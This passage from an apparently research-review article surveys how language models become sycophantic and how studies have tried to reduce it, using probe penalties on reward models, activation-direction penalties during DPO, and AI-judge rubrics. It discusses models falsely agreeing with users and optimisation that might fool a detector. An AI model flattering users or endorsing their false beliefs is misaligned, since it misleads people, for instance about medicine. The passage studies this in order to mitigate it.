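The limit they chose is also modest. A model that falsely agrees 30% of the time still gives bad medical advice, and the base policy may have learned to do this from demonstrations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases,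 by 4.2 points on average. For models like these, stopping amplification would leave most of the sycophancy in place. A developer could set a larger penalty (in the example, a penalty of 2 lowers agreement to 14%), but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one target to another.

### Detecting agreement inside the model

The penalty needs a detector that recognises when a user's belief is false and when a response endorses it. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reducing sycophancy is fairly straightforward with a reliable detector. Keeping the detector reliable while the policy trains against it is harder. Users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement, and optimisation will favour any endorsement that the detector misses.

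Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, detected sycophancy with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the reward model's internal activations. They trained the probe on about 400 examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, then subtracted a multiple of its score from the reward. Training it only on opinion questions would have taught it to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round, so they added questions with known answers, where they labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

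For the test, a language model commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and Papadatos and Freedman measured how much the user's opinion changed the tone of the comments. When they used best-of-N with up to 32 samples and the open reward model UltraRM, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as $N$ grew. With the penalty, they followed it less closely. This result is encouraging, but choosing among 32 samples is much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, which is more likely to find text that fools the probe. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on general response quality for later work.

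Penalising individual responses seems to work only if some of them are visibly sycophantic. On the OLMo 3 data, Fel and colleagues found that such penalties did little more than lowering the learning rate would, reducing the benefits of training along with the sycophancy. They had more success penalising the reasons for a preference. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with sycophancy, and penalised the model when the difference in DPO's implicit reward between the two responses depended on that direction.

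With this penalty, sycophancy stayed at its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all its gains on general benchmarks. The penalty worked on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A newly fitted probe could still detect sycophancy afterwards, so training had not simply hidden it. However, several other ways of measuring the dependence failed. The test of sycophancy was also narrow. It counted how often the model changed its answer to a factual question after the user said the answer was wrong, and its definition included cases where the user was right.

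### Replacing raters with a rubric

Shapira and colleagues take their results as support for replacing human judgements with explicit rules or supervision by AI models. That removes the raters' biases from the reward, but someone still has to specify the criteria those models use to judge responses.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately searched for the 20 values whose rubrics increased inappropriate agreement in their experiment. They started with 3,602 values that other researchers had observed in real conversations with AI, and had a language model rate how likely each was to encourage sycophancy. They then tested 200 of the riskiest by asking which of two responses a judge devoted to that value would choose, and picked 20 from the top 50. The rubric for supportiveness, which had the largest effect, rewarded responses that validate users' views and penalised those that "challenge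 the user's position".

Among the values picked at random, emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations reduced it. The rubrics may explain the difference. The self-expression rubric rewarded making the user feel "understood and validated", and the realistic-expectations rubric penalised leaving clearly unrealistic assumptions uncorrected.

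A written rubric does have an advantage over human raters, because a developer can find the sentence that rewards agreement and delete it. The AI judge applying the rubric may still have biases that aren't in it. In controlled pairs of responses from Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges preferred the more agreeable response far more often than people did. But Papadatos and Freedman found that selecting responses with a reward model trained entirely on AI preferences reduced sycophancy, even without their penalty. They suggest that the model had no direct human bias to learn from, or that it was too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

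### Deciding which preferences are errors

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the practice by saying they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for their questions. Many people judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be true, and most would presumably accept the correction once they saw why. A rater who doesn't know that antibiotics have no effect on viruses would presumably accept correction too.

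The defence is weaker for personal advice. Someone who prefers a sympathetic reply about a quarrel to a blunt one hasn't made an error in probability, and may know what they are choosing. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends giving user satisfaction less weight when it conflicts with appropriate correction, and describes this as "a change in what counts as successful alignment". Following this recommendation requires a judgement about which corrections are appropriate. Developers make the same kind of judgement when they tell an AI judge what counts as a bias, label a claim invalid, set an acceptable rate of agreement or write a rubric. These judgements are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and collecting more comparisons would not settle them.

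Developers could settle some of them by asking raters. Horter and colleagues' target is what a person would choose without the bias. A developer can partly check this by giving raters the relevant facts and asking whether they stand by their choice. If a rater changes their mind about the antibiotics response, discounting the first answer respects what they want. If they still prefer to be agreed with, the developer may have good reasons to train the model to correct them anyway, such as the harm from taking the wrong medicine, but can no longer justify doing so as a better estimate of that rater's preferences.
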